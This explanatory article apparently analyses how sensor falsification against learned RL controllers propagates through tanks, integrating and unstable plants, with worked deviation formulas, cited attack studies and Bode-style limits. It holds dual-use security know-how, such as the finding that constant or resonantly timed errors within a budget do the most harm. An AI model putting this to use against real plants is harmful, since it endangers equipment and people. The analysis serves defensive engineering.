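# How plant dynamics damp or amplify falsified sensor readings in learned control

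## The control loop, the learned policy and the false reading

Automatic control keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a liquid level or the speed of a car, near a chosen value by measuring it and acting on the measurement. Engineers usually write the rule that turns measurements into actions by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds the rule by trial and error. With either kind of rule, if a fault or an intruder alters a sensor value on its way to the controller, the controller issues a command based on the false value, and the physical system moves in response. How far it moves, and whether it comes back, depends on the physics as well as on the controller.

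### The parts of the loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how sensors send measurements to a controller, which compares them with setpoints (target values) and sends commands to actuators such as valves and motors. The process changes, the sensors produce new signals, and the loop repeats. The physical system being controlled is the plant. In a learned controller, the function that turns readings into commands is the policy.

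A heated tank, adapted from the process-control lesson *Heated Tank* (2006), gives all of this some numbers. The values are round ones for illustration. Cold water enters at 20 °C, warm water leaves, and vapour condensing in a coil supplies the heat. The tank holds 20 minutes' worth of flow. The controller can set the vapour temperature anywhere from 60 to 140 °C. With T for the water temperature, V for the vapour temperature and time in minutes, the energy balance comes down to

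$$10\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{20 + V}{2} - T.$$

With the vapour at 100 °C, the right-hand side is zero when the water is at 60 °C, so the water stays at that temperature, which we take as the setpoint. A thermometer sends a reading every minute (the sampling interval), and the controller holds each command until the next reading arrives. An alarm sounds at 65 °C. At 70 °C, the safety limit, a separate system shuts off the heat whatever the controller commands. *Heated Tank* describes the same layers: ordinary control within operating limits, an alarm above them, and a shutdown procedure above that. The margin is the distance from the plant's present state to the safety limit. At the setpoint, it is 10 degrees.

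The 10 on the left of the equation is the time constant, in minutes. If the vapour temperature is raised to 110 °C, the water temperature moves towards 65 °C, but after 10 minutes it has completed only about 63% of the change. The figure is 95% after three time constants and 99% after five, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara. The response would be slower with a larger tank at the same flow, and faster with a coil that passed heat more readily.

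Dead time is the delay before a process starts to respond. Long pipes are a common cause. In an example from the chemical engineers' society AIChE, water moving at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach a thermometer at the far end of a 100-metre pipe. The time constant is measured from the start of the response, so the dead time adds to it without overlapping, as the tutorial site Control Guru explains. In practice the two are harder to separate. McMillan, in *Better Process Control by Understanding Self-Regulating Process Dynamics*, points out that a test on a real loop measures the valve, the sensor and the electronics along with the process, and that a series of small lags looks much like dead time.

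The tank is in steady operation while heat in and heat out balance. A change of setpoint or a slug of colder feed water puts it in a transient until the temperature settles again. The margin can differ considerably between these two states. If an operator raises the setpoint to 65 °C and the water overshoots to 67 °C, the margin falls from ten degrees to three.

### Three kinds of plant

Engineers classify plants with a simple test described by McMillan. They put the controller in manual, change the command once, hold it there, and watch how the plant responds.

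A self-regulating plant settles at a new value after its input changes. The heated tank does this, and so does a pan of soup on a low flame. Soup loses heat faster as it gets hotter, so its temperature stops rising when it loses heat as fast as the flame supplies it.

An integrating plant drifts. A bath with the tap running and the plug in is an example, because it fills just as fast when it is nearly full as when it is nearly empty, until it overflows. *Operability of Processes* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2006) gives the industrial example of a tank with a pumped outlet. If an engineer matches the outflow to the inflow and leaves, and the inflow then rises slightly, the tank will eventually overflow.

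Without control, an open-loop unstable plant keeps moving away from its operating point after a small disturbance. A broom balanced upright on a palm, for example, falls faster the further it leans. Chemical reactors that give off heat can behave the same way, because a hotter reaction runs faster and releases more heat. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exothermic Tank Reactor* (2006) analyzes a reactor with illustrative parameters and three steady-state temperatures of about 327, 444 and 579 kelvin. The lowest and highest are stable, but almost nothing reacts at the lowest. At the middle one, a slight disturbance sends the reactor either 117 degrees down or 135 degrees up.

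These are matters of degree. A self-regulating tank with a nearly closed outlet valve has to fill a long way before the added depth raises the outflow to match the inflow, and it may overflow first. McMillan calls a plant "near integrating" when its time constant is much longer than its dead time, because its response resembles a ramp over the period that matters to the controller. For a brief falsification, then, what matters is how the plant responds during those seconds or minutes, and where it would eventually end up may not matter.

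With a working controller attached, all three kinds of plant can look equally steady on a chart. If the heated tank gets a wrong command for a minute and then the correct steady command again, the water returns to 60 °C by itself. The bath and the broom need the controller to bring them back, and the controller acts on the sensor reading, so a false reading corrupts the only restoring influence they have. McMillan notes that integrating and runaway processes without enough control action can ramp or accelerate until they hit an equipment limit or trip a safety system.

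### Where a learned policy comes from, and why it can be steep

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of steps. At each step the policy receives the plant's state and produces a command, the plant moves to a new state, and a formula written by the designers computes a reward, a number that is high when things go well. For the tank, the reward might fall with each degree the temperature is from 60 °C. Training, usually in a simulator, adjusts the policy over many runs to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The policy is normally a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by a table of weights and apply a nonlinear function to the result.

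That procedure doesn't favour smooth behaviour unless the designers add it. A policy that gives very different commands at 60.0 and 60.2 °C loses no reward if the simulated runs still go well. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes policies on real robots that are so sensitive to their inputs that slight observation noise can set off extreme actions and then oscillation. A network's layers can compound this sensitivity. If each of three layers can amplify a difference fourfold, the whole network may amplify it up to 64-fold. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) limits this compounding by dividing each layer's weights by the largest amplification the layer can produce.

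The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

$$\|\pi(x) - \pi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for every pair of readings x and y, where π is the policy. It is a worst case over all inputs, and it has two drawbacks. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large networks. And one number cannot fit everywhere: as *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues, a single global cap can keep the policy from reaching the best solution, since some regions call for sharper reactions than others. For a particular false reading the local figure is more informative. The policy slope is the change in command per unit change in reading near a given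 operating point. A policy that already has the heater at full power has a slope of zero for a reading that falls a little lower. The same policy may be very steep near the setpoint.

### The false reading in symbols

Write s for the true state of the plant, d for the falsification, a for the command and f for the plant's own physics. Then at each step t

$$a_t = \pi(s_t + d_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

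The policy acts on the falsified reading s + d, but the plant evolves from its true state s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds this mismatch to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Its example is a car that plans a route clear of a wall but hits the wall because its position reading is wrong. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes falsified readings from tampering with the command after the policy issues it, and from changes to the plant itself, such as a slippery road or a shifted load on a robot.

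In the tank example, a simple policy sets the vapour to 100 °C, plus 2 degrees for every degree the reading falls below 60, so the policy slope is −2. The water is at 60 °C but the thermometer's signal arrives as 55, so d is −5. The policy commands 110 °C instead of 100, and the water starts to warm. One minute later the signal is correct again, but the water is slightly warmer than it would have been. The deviation is the gap between the path the plant takes and the path it would have taken without the falsification. From this moment, how the deviation changes depends only on the plant and the policy's responses to true readings.

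The falsification d reaches the plant only through the command, so if π(s + d) equals π(s), it has no effect, however large it is. It also needs some limit, or the problem is trivial. Most studies set a per-step budget, a cap ε on the size of each d separately. This limits how wrong any one reading can be, but it doesn't limit how many readings are wrong or for how long. Zhang and colleagues assume for their theory that the falsification follows one rule that depends only on the current state, not on time. A falsification that starts at noon and stops at five past falls outside that assumption, and they leave such cases to future work.

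An intruder can falsify a reading without inventing a value, by blocking the sensor's signal. *Driving Cyber-Physical Systems to Unsafe Operating Conditions by Timing DoS Attacks* (Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014) studies this kind of attack. Most industrial controllers run in cycles and use the last value in memory, so when the signal is blocked they keep working from a stale reading. In the notation above, d is then the old state minus the present one. It starts at zero and grows only as the plant moves, so a stale reading remains correct while the plant is perfectly steady.

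### Wrong command, lower score, crossed limit

Studies of false readings report at least three things as damage: the policy issues a command that it would not have issued on the true reading, the total reward over a run falls, or the plant enters a state that it must not enter. These are different kinds of harm rather than degrees of the same one.

In the tank, a wrong command does not necessarily cause a shutdown. Even if the policy wrongly commanded vapour at 110 °C for hours, the water would settle at 65 °C, which is hot enough to set off the alarm but five degrees below the shutdown temperature.

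A rise or fall in reward is a poor guide to safety. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measure reward separately from safety cost, which counts violations. They call a problem "tempting" when some policies earn more reward than the best permitted one by breaking the safety constraint. In such a problem, the best permitted policy uses its whole allowance of violations on average. A false reading that pushes it over that allowance may well increase its reward.

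Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, measured both reward and safety violations while altering the readings at every step of a run. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the largest attack budget lowered the average reward from 256.5 to 246.7, a loss of about 4% that an operator could easily put down to chance. The average number of steps over the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93. For a simulated drone that had to stay within a corridor and under a speed limit, increasing the budget raised reward from 829 to 964 and violations from about 9 to 256 in runs of 300 steps. The drone earned 1,137 on true readings, so the attack did reduce its reward, but by the least at the budget that caused the most violations. Lower reward can also go with safer behaviour. Simulated cars that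 had learned to drive more slowly earned 721 to 794 on true readings, against 853 for the usual policy, and never broke the limits under the two smaller budgets.

Even the total number of violations per run can mislead when runs end early. In another drone task, Fan and colleagues found that larger budgets caused up to 94% of runs to end early, which lowered the total per run even though the rate per step nearly tripled.

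Crossing a limit does not by itself cause an accident, either. Krotofil and colleagues distinguish a plant whose safety system still works, and which therefore goes into emergency shutdown, from one where the intruder has disabled that system too. They remark that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". This applies to a learned policy as much as to a computer network, because whether fooling the policy leads to damage also depends on the physics of the plant.

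Liu and colleagues offer a formal link between the first step and the last. If someone falsifies a single reading by at most ε, the expected later safety cost rises by no more than

$$2L\varepsilon\,C\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

L is the steepness of the policy, here the rate at which its probabilities of choosing each command shift with the reading. C is the largest cost a single step can incur, p is the highest probability that any one command takes the plant straight into an unsafe state, and γ is the discount that makes later costs count for less. The bound is sound, and its first factors make sense because a false reading can do little harm if the policy is flat or the falsification is tiny. Liu and colleagues read p as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states, but p barely affects the bound. With a typical γ of 0.99, the bracket becomes p + 99, so reducing p from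 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 1%. The 99 comes from assuming that everything after the false reading goes as badly as possible.

That formula includes neither a time constant nor a dead time. It gives a slow tank of water and a balanced broom the same upper bound if their policies are equally steep and p is the same, although the tank drifts back to its earlier level and the broom falls within a second or two. The bound therefore doesn't show what determines whether the plant crosses its safety limit after a false reading has produced a wrong command.

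## Linear theory: how inertia and time constants filter a false reading

The simplest linear model with a time constant has one variable. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) consider this model sufficient when a single variable captures the storage of mass, momentum or energy. Their examples include the speed of a car, the level in a tank and the concentration in a well-mixed volume. If the policy is also linear, the deviation after a false reading has an exact formula.

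### The deviation equation

Let x(k) be the plant's variable at sample k, measured from the setpoint, and u(k) the command, measured from the neutral value that would hold the plant there. Then

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k).$$

Here a is the fraction of its distance from the setpoint that the plant keeps over one sampling interval if the command is neutral, and b is how far one unit of command moves it in that interval. For a self-regulating plant with time constant τ and sampling interval h,

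$$a = e^{-h/\tau}, \qquad b = g\,(1-a),$$

where g, the plant gain, is the eventual change in x per unit of command.

The policy pushes against the error it reads, so u = −K(x + d), where d is the false part of the reading. Substituting this gives

$$x(k+1) = (a - bK)\,x(k) - bK\,d(k).$$

Without the falsification, the same plant would follow the same equation with d = 0. Subtracting one path from the other leaves the deviation e:

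$$e(k+1) = (a - bK)\,e(k) - bK\,d(k).$$

The last term is the effect of the current false reading. The policy multiplies the error by K and reverses its sign, and the plant turns a fraction b of the resulting command into movement. The factor a − bK multiplies the existing deviation. The plant's physics alone would leave a fraction a of that deviation, and the policy removes a further bK because the true deviation also shows up in the reading and the policy corrects it. A larger K therefore lets more of the false reading into the plant, but it also makes the resulting deviation decay faster, as long as a − bK stays between 0 and 1.

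The state x no longer appears in the deviation equation, so in a linear loop a given falsification causes the same deviation during a transient as in steady operation. Timing still matters because the margin may be smaller during a transient, but if the deviation itself depends on timing, something in the loop is not linear.

### Why K stands for the policy slope

For the policy u = −K(x + d), the policy slope is −K. Neural policies aren't straight lines, but many consist of straight pieces. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, study exactly this one-variable plant with a small network of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Their units have no constant offsets, so each is active on only one side of the setpoint. However many units there are, the whole network comes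 down to two numbers, a slope for readings above the setpoint and a slope for readings below it. If |a − bK| is below 1 for both, x shrinks at every step. (They write the policy with a plus sign, so their condition reads |a + bK| < 1.)

Larger networks have more linear pieces, each covering a region of readings. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with two hidden layers, of 36 and 10 ReLUs, to balance a real pendulum on a cart. Its inputs are the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the speed of each. Within each region, the motor voltage is a constant plus the sum of the readings, each multiplied by its own fixed slope.

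When a controller has several readings and commands, K becomes a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) treats a neural policy's Jacobian at the resting point as its feedback gain, and derives local stability from how close that gain is to the optimal gain matrix. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) computes the slopes explicitly. Its network takes the motion a simulated character should follow and outputs a feedback matrix, which the policy multiplies by the character's state.

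Each step of a nonlinear plant multiplies a small deviation by the plant's own slope plus the product of its response to the command and the policy slope. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) writes the total effect from one time to a later one as the product of these factors. In the linear plant, every factor is a − bK.

When the false reading is large, the two K's in the deviation equation may differ. Suppose a policy has a slope of −5 near the setpoint but flattens further away, so that a reading 10 too low raises the command by 20 rather than 50. The K in the push term is then 2, the size of the average slope over the gap, while the K in the recovery term is 5, the size of the local slope. The calculations below use a single K.

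### One wrong reading, a lasting error and an alternating one

Take a small heated tank with a time constant of 100 seconds, a sampling interval of 1 second, a plant gain of 1 and K = 5. Then

$$a = e^{-0.01} = 0.99005, \quad b = 0.00995, \quad bK = 0.04975, \quad a - bK = 0.9403.$$

If one reading is 10 degrees too low, the policy raises the command by 50 for a second. With a gain of 1, that command would eventually warm the water by 50 degrees, but in one second the tank completes only about 1% of the change:

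$$0.04975 \times 10 = 0.4975.$$

The water ends up 0.50 degrees too warm. The deviation then shrinks to 94.03% of its previous value each second, so it halves every ln 2 / 0.0616 = 11.3 seconds. Without the policy's correction, it would take 69 seconds to halve.

If the thermometer goes on reading 10 degrees low, each second adds another 0.4975 to what remains of the earlier pushes. The deviation stops growing when the new push equals the loss:

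$$e = 0.9403\,e + 0.4975 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{0.4975}{0.0597} = 8.33.$$

The water is then 8.3 degrees too warm, but the thermometer shows it 1.7 degrees too cold, so the policy is still heating.

Now let the error flip between 10 low and 10 high at every sample. Each push largely cancels the one before. Once the swing is regular, the deviation has the same size at every sample but the opposite sign, so

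$$-e = 0.9403\,e - 0.4975 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{0.4975}{1.9403} = 0.256.$$

The 0.26 figure applies only after the loop has settled into that pattern. The first push moves the water by 0.50, as any single error of 10 would, because no earlier push offsets it.

| Deviation in degrees after | 1 s | 2 s | 10 s | 60 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one reading wrong by 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
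| constant error of 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 3.83 | 8.13 | 8.33 |
| error of 10, alternating sign | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

All three falsifications satisfy the same per-step budget of 10, but the constant error eventually moves the tank temperature about 32 times as far as the alternating one. Under a given budget, the effect depends on how long the error persists and whether its sign changes. Tests with random noise can therefore be misleading. If the sign of each error of 10 is set by coin toss, the typical (root-mean-square) deviation is about 1.5 degrees. An engineer might conclude from this that the loop copes well with errors of 10, but a drifting thermometer could still take the water more than 8 degrees off.

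The larger heated tank from the previous section, with its 10-minute time constant, behaves the same way. A single reading that is 5 °C too low leaves the water 0.48 °C too warm, and this deviation then halves about every 3.3 minutes. If the error persists, the water settles at 62.5 °C, below the 65 °C alarm.

### The worst sequence within a budget

A less regular falsification could in principle do more damage than any of these three. For a linear loop, there is an exact answer. The response to a single error of size 1 is the loop's impulse response, here

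$$-bK,\quad -bK(a-bK),\quad -bK(a-bK)^2,\ \ldots$$

The deviation at any moment is the sum of such responses, each scaled by its own false reading. If no reading is wrong by more than ε, the deviation cannot exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. The lecture notes *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) also prove the converse, that some permitted sequence comes as close to this limit as one likes. Its errors all have size ε, with signs chosen so that every contribution adds up in the same direction at the end. For the tank,

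$$10 \times 0.04975 \times (1 + 0.9403 + 0.9403^2 + \cdots) = 10 \times \frac{0.04975}{0.0597} = 8.33.$$

This equals the figure for the constant error, so no error sequence within the budget is worse than a constant one. The general rule in the notes is that a constant input is the worst case if the impulse response never changes sign.

In terms of the plant and the policy, the sum is

$$\frac{gK}{1+gK},$$

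which contains neither the time constant nor the sampling interval. The limit for the small tank would be 8.33 degrees even if its time constant were an hour. Inertia determines how quickly a lasting falsification does its damage, but it doesn't reduce the final amount. The fraction is also always below 1, so a self-regulating plant with a moderately steep policy never strays further than the reading is wrong.

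That last conclusion fails if the policy is so steep that it overcorrects within a single sampling interval. In the tank this happens when K exceeds 99.5, which makes a − bK negative. With K = 150, it is about −0.50, and the impulse response changes sign at every step. A constant error of 10 degrees still moves the tank by only 9.9 degrees, but an error of the same size that changes sign at every step can move it by up to 30. Resonance and delay can produce similar build-up at much gentler slopes.

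Testing the loop with steady sine waves won't always reveal the worst-case amplification. According to *The ℓ∞ induced norm*, the true peak may be up to 2n + 1 times the largest sine-wave amplification, where n is the number of poles, roughly the number of separate lags. For the original tank with K = 5, the two match.

### Plants that drift or run away

An integrating plant keeps all of its displacement if the command is neutral, so a = 1. Let b be 0.01, almost the same as in the tank, and keep K = 5. One reading wrong by 10 moves this plant by 0.50, and the deviation halves every 13.5 seconds. A constant error moves it by

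$$10 \times \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95} = 10.$$

The plant comes to rest only when the command is neutral, which requires the false reading to equal the setpoint. The true value then differs from the setpoint by exactly the error in the reading.

Suppose a deviation in an unstable plant, if left alone, grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 100 seconds. Then a = 1.01005, and the matching input strength is b = 0.01005. One wrong reading again moves the plant by 0.50, and the deviation then halves every 17 seconds. A constant error of 10 now moves the plant by 12.5, because the plant pushes in the direction of the deviation. Under alternating errors, the size of the deviation settles at 0.26 in all three plants.

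These differences are fairly small at K = 5, but the policy slope has a large effect. For the unstable plant, the worst case is K/(K − 1) times the error, so it rises as the policy gets flatter, to 20 at K = 2 and 60 at K = 1.2. The loop is not stable at K = 1 or less. For the self-regulating tank, K = 1.2 lowers the worst case from 8.3 to 5.5. Braslavsky and Middleton make the corresponding point about control design in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*: low-gain feedback is useful for stable plants but causes sensitivity problems for unstable ones. A training penalty that smooths a learned policy could therefore protect a tank but make a balancing robot more vulnerable to a biased sensor.

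### When the policy stops correcting

All of these recoveries depend on the policy responding to true readings. A valve can't open further than fully open, and a heater has a maximum power. As Åström and Murray explain, an actuator at its limit breaks the feedback loop, because it stays there whatever the plant does. In the deviation equation K becomes zero, and what remains is

$$e(k+1) = a\,e(k).$$

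A policy with a flat region has the same effect there, even if the actuator has power to spare.

Learned policies may spend a lot of time in this condition. Xu and Tran limited their pendulum's commands to 10 volts in either direction during training, to match the motor. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) finds that policies trained on common benchmarks without a penalty on large commands can become "bang-bang", switching between one actuator limit and the other. Such a policy has zero slope almost everywhere and an extremely steep step at the switching point. A false reading has no effect unless it crosses the switching point, in which case it sends the actuator to the opposite limit.

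Saturation also limits how much a false reading can change the command. If the tank's command can move by at most 60 from neutral, a reading 12 degrees too low already drives it to the limit, and a reading 1,000 degrees too low has no greater effect. In either case, the water warms by only 0.60 degrees in one second.

The danger comes when the command stays wrong. The table shows how long each plant takes to use up a margin of 10 if its command is stuck. The plants start at the setpoint, except in the last row, where an earlier false reading has left a deviation of 0.5.

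| Command stuck at | Self-regulating | Integrating | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 above neutral | 18 s | 17 s | 15 s |
| 8 above neutral | never, settles at 8 | 125 s | 81 s |
| neutral, deviation 0.5 | never, halves every 69 s | never, stays at 0.5 | 300 s |

The type of plant makes little difference when the wrong command is at full strength, because 15 to 18 seconds is too short for the tank's self-regulation or the unstable plant's growth to have much effect. The plants behave quite differently under a weaker command. In the last row, the wrong command is no longer acting, but the unstable plant still crosses its limit five minutes later.

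A falsification can also remove the correction by replacing the reading instead of shifting it. Suppose the small tank's reading freezes at 1 degree below the setpoint. The policy holds its command at 5, and the water warms toward 5 degrees above the setpoint. If the sensor instead read 1 degree too low, the reading would still rise as the water warmed, and the policy would stop the warming at 0.83 degrees above the setpoint, one sixth of the deviation that the frozen reading causes.

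In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) analyse a more general case, in which a controller relies on an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and corrects its estimate with each measurement. A detector raises an alarm if a measurement is too far from the prediction. An intruder who controls all the sensors can keep every measurement within the detector's threshold, and the observer then no longer corrects its estimate against the real plant. For a stable plant, they bound the resulting error with the continuous-time version of the worst-case sum. For an unstable plant, the error can grow without bound and without triggering an alarm, so they conclude that such a plant needs a local controller to stabilise it. They also find that if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, the error bound under attack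 is at least as large as the normal bound, and in practice usually larger, so a safety system designed around the normal bound may fail to act.

Even correct readings may come too late for an unstable plant. Medioli, Seron and Middleton, in *Best Possible Region of Attraction for a Class of Unstable Systems*, give the limits for a plant with one unstable state x₁, growth rate a₁₁ and input strength b₁:

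$$-\frac{b_1 u_{\max}}{a_{11}} < x_1 < -\frac{b_1 u_{\min}}{a_{11}}.$$

Outside this range no policy can bring the plant back, because the plant moves away from the setpoint faster than the actuator can push it back at full power. In the unstable example, a₁₁ and b₁ are both 0.01 per second. If the command can move by 60 either way, the range ends 60 from the setpoint, far beyond the safety limit at 10. If the command can move by only 8, the range ends at 8, inside the safety limit.

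With that weaker actuator, the linear formula doesn't show that the plant will run away if the sensor error grows too large. A constant error of 6 moves the plant by 7.5, as the formula predicts. For an error of 7, the formula predicts 8.75, but holding the plant there would take more than the 8 that the actuator can supply, so the plant runs away.

A stronger actuator doesn't allow more time to correct a full-strength wrong command, because it also pushes harder in the wrong direction. If the actuator's limits are equal in both directions, a plant that starts at the setpoint reaches the point of no return in the time an uncontrolled deviation takes to double, which is 69 seconds in the example. Stein (2003) gives a growth rate of 6 per second for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, in some flight conditions. At that rate, the time is 0.12 seconds, assuming the control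 surface moves instantly.

Real control surfaces also have a maximum speed, and this limit too can destabilize the loop. In Stein's simulations of an X-29 controller, small pilot commands produced the response that linear theory predicts. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. Stein cites media reports that blamed this kind of instability for the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter.

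### Time constant, sampling interval and duration

For a lasting error on a self-regulating plant, the deviation after a duration D is roughly

$$\frac{gK}{1+gK}\;d\,\left(1 - e^{-(1+gK)D/\tau}\right)$$

in size, provided that the plant is sampled often. The time scale in the exponent is τ/(1 + gK), or about 17 seconds for the small tank with K = 5. A falsification much shorter than this moves the plant roughly in proportion to its duration, by gKdD/τ. One that lasts several times longer does nearly all the damage it can.

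This approximation leaves out the sampling interval, which strongly affects how much one false reading matters. If the tank is sampled every 0.1 seconds, one reading that is wrong by 10 degrees changes the tank's temperature by 0.05 degrees. If it is sampled every 10 seconds, the same error changes the temperature by 4.8 degrees, because the policy holds the wrong command for the whole interval. The deviations are much closer when the error lasts 10 seconds in each case. The temperature changes by 3.8 degrees after 100 false readings at the fast rate, 3.8 after ten readings a second apart, and 4.8 after the single slow one. The effect of "ten falsified steps" is therefore hard to judge without knowing the length of a step and the plant's time constant. In Xu and Tran's pendulum simulation, ten steps last a tenth of a second.

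Even within one plant, the time operators have to respond depends heavily on which sensor is blocked. In a simulated chemical plant, Krotofil and colleagues blocked each sensor in turn at the most damaging moment. The plant reached its shutdown limits after 39 minutes when they blocked the reactor temperature signal, and after more than 22 hours when they blocked the flow signal for one of the raw materials.

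More inertia gives operators more time, but it also slows the recovery. If the small tank's time constant were 1,000 seconds instead of 100, one reading wrong by 10 would change the water temperature by only 0.05 degrees, but the deviation would take 115 seconds to halve instead of 11. The accumulated deviation is 8.3 degree-seconds with either time constant. The slower tank is safer if the water must not cross a temperature limit even briefly. If the harm depends on the accumulated error, as it might for a product that spoils gradually, the extra inertia doesn't help.

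Slow recovery also lets errors accumulate. Suppose one reading in every ten is 10 degrees too low. In the faster tank, about 46% of each deviation decays before the next false reading, and the peaks level off at 1.08 degrees. In the slower tank, only 6% decays, and the peaks climb to 0.86 degrees. Ten times the inertia therefore reduces the effect of recurring false readings by only about 20%, compared with 90% for a single false reading.

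## Linear theory: how feedback, delay and controller memory can amplify it

With a moderately steep policy, the heated tank's temperature never deviated by more than the thermometer's error. This limit depended on the assumptions that the water started to respond as soon as the command changed and that the policy used only the latest reading. Real plants have dead time, and many controllers have some memory. Either can let a small false reading move the plant by several times the size of the error, or keep the plant moving after the reading is correct again.

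### How much of a sensor error reaches the plant

Sine waves are the usual test signal because a linear loop turns one sine wave into another of the same frequency and changes only its size and timing. At a given frequency, let P be the plant's response to the command and C the controller's response to the reading. Both are complex numbers: the length gives the change in size and the angle gives the shift in timing. The deviation is e = Pu, and the controller reacts to the deviation and the false reading together, so u = −C(e + d). Eliminating u gives

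$$e = -\frac{PC}{1+PC}\,d = -T\,d.$$

T is the complementary sensitivity function. For the small tank (time constant 100 seconds, plant gain 1) with a policy slope of magnitude 5, the size of T is 0.83 for a constant error and falls steadily as the error varies faster. The two ends of this curve give the previous section's figures of 8.33 and 0.26 degrees for constant and alternating errors of 10 degrees.

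The sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + PC), is the fraction of an outside disturbance, such as a slug of colder feed water, that remains after the feedback has acted. The two definitions add up to

$$S + T = 1.$$

At slope 5, the policy removes five-sixths of a lasting disturbance but also passes five-sixths of a lasting sensor error on to the water. A policy that removes 99% of slow disturbances will pass about 99% of any slow sensor error on to the plant.

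According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, T is also the response of the output to the setpoint. A controller that acts on the difference between the setpoint and the reading cannot distinguish a reading that is 1 degree too low from a setpoint raised by 1 degree, so it warms the water equally in both cases. Good tracking needs T close to 1 at low frequencies, but the plant then follows slow drift in the thermometer just as closely. Better tuning or longer training won't change this while the thermometer is the only source of information about the temperature.

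The notes recommend making PC small at high frequencies, because measurement noise tends to be fast. That works for noise, but someone who falsifies a reading can choose a slow error.

### Ten seconds of dead time

Suppose the tank's heat now arrives through a long pipe, so each command takes 10 seconds to have any effect. This dead time shifts the peak in the size of T from a constant error to an error at an intermediate frequency. The peak value depends strongly on the policy slope.

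| | Peak of T at slope 5 | Peak of T at slope 12 | Unstable above slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy updates continuously | 0.84 | 3.4 | 16.35 |
| policy holds each command for 1 second | 0.85 | 4.1 | 15.59 |

At slope 5, the dead time barely changes the peak. At slope 12, an error that swings 1 degree either way can swing the water temperature by 3.4 degrees either way. This peak occurs near 0.15 radians per second, or one full swing every 42 seconds. Holding each command for a second acts like roughly another half second of delay, which raises the peak from 3.4 to 4.1.

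Timing causes the amplification. When the thermometer reads furthest below the true temperature, the policy turns up the heat. The extra heat reaches the tank 10 seconds later, almost a quarter of the cycle. The water keeps warming while it receives extra heat, so it is warmest about another quarter of a cycle after that. By then the thermometer error has reversed and makes the water look too warm. The water really is too warm, so the error adds to the real excess in the reading. The policy then cuts the heat much more than it would for the error alone, which makes the next swing larger.

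The growth stops because each trip around the loop returns only part of the swing, 81% at slope 12 and this frequency. If the returns were perfectly in step, they would add up to 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + …, or about 4.2 times the sensor error. They are slightly out of step, so the total is 3.4 times. At a slope of 16.35, a swing at a slightly higher frequency returns at full size and perfectly in step, so the oscillation continues even without sensor error.

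A slower error produces less build-up because the correction arrives well before half a cycle has passed. A faster one also produces less, because the tank has too little time to respond.

Dead time makes the effect of even one false reading last longer. At slope 12, the deviation halves every 5 seconds without dead time. With dead time, it oscillates with a period of about 43 seconds, and the swings take 39 seconds to halve. A second false reading half a minute later would therefore arrive before the swings from the first had halved.

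The actuator's range limits how far a sensor error can swing the water. In the sampled loop at slope 12, an error of 1 degree at the worst frequency swings the water by 4.1 degrees and the command by 59 either way, just inside the limit of 60 used earlier. Much larger errors push the command against its limits, and the amplification falls. A command that flipped between its limits every 22 seconds would swing the water by 6.6 degrees, which is well below what the linear formula predicts for large errors but still two-thirds of a 10-degree margin.

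The stability limit is roughly proportional to the time constant divided by the dead time. Doubling the dead time to 20 seconds lowers the limit from 16.35 to 8.5, so the policy with slope 12 would oscillate even without a false reading. If a simulator leaves out the dead time, a policy trained in it may have a slope that is stable there but unstable on the real plant.

### Bode's integral

Engineers might hope to shape the controller so that S is small everywhere. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode found that for most loops this is impossible. Suppose the closed loop is stable, neither the plant nor the controller is unstable by itself, and PC falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies ω, or falls off at least that fast and includes dead time. Then

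$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. If a controller halves disturbances over one band of frequencies, it must double them over another band of the same width, or amplify them less over a wider one.

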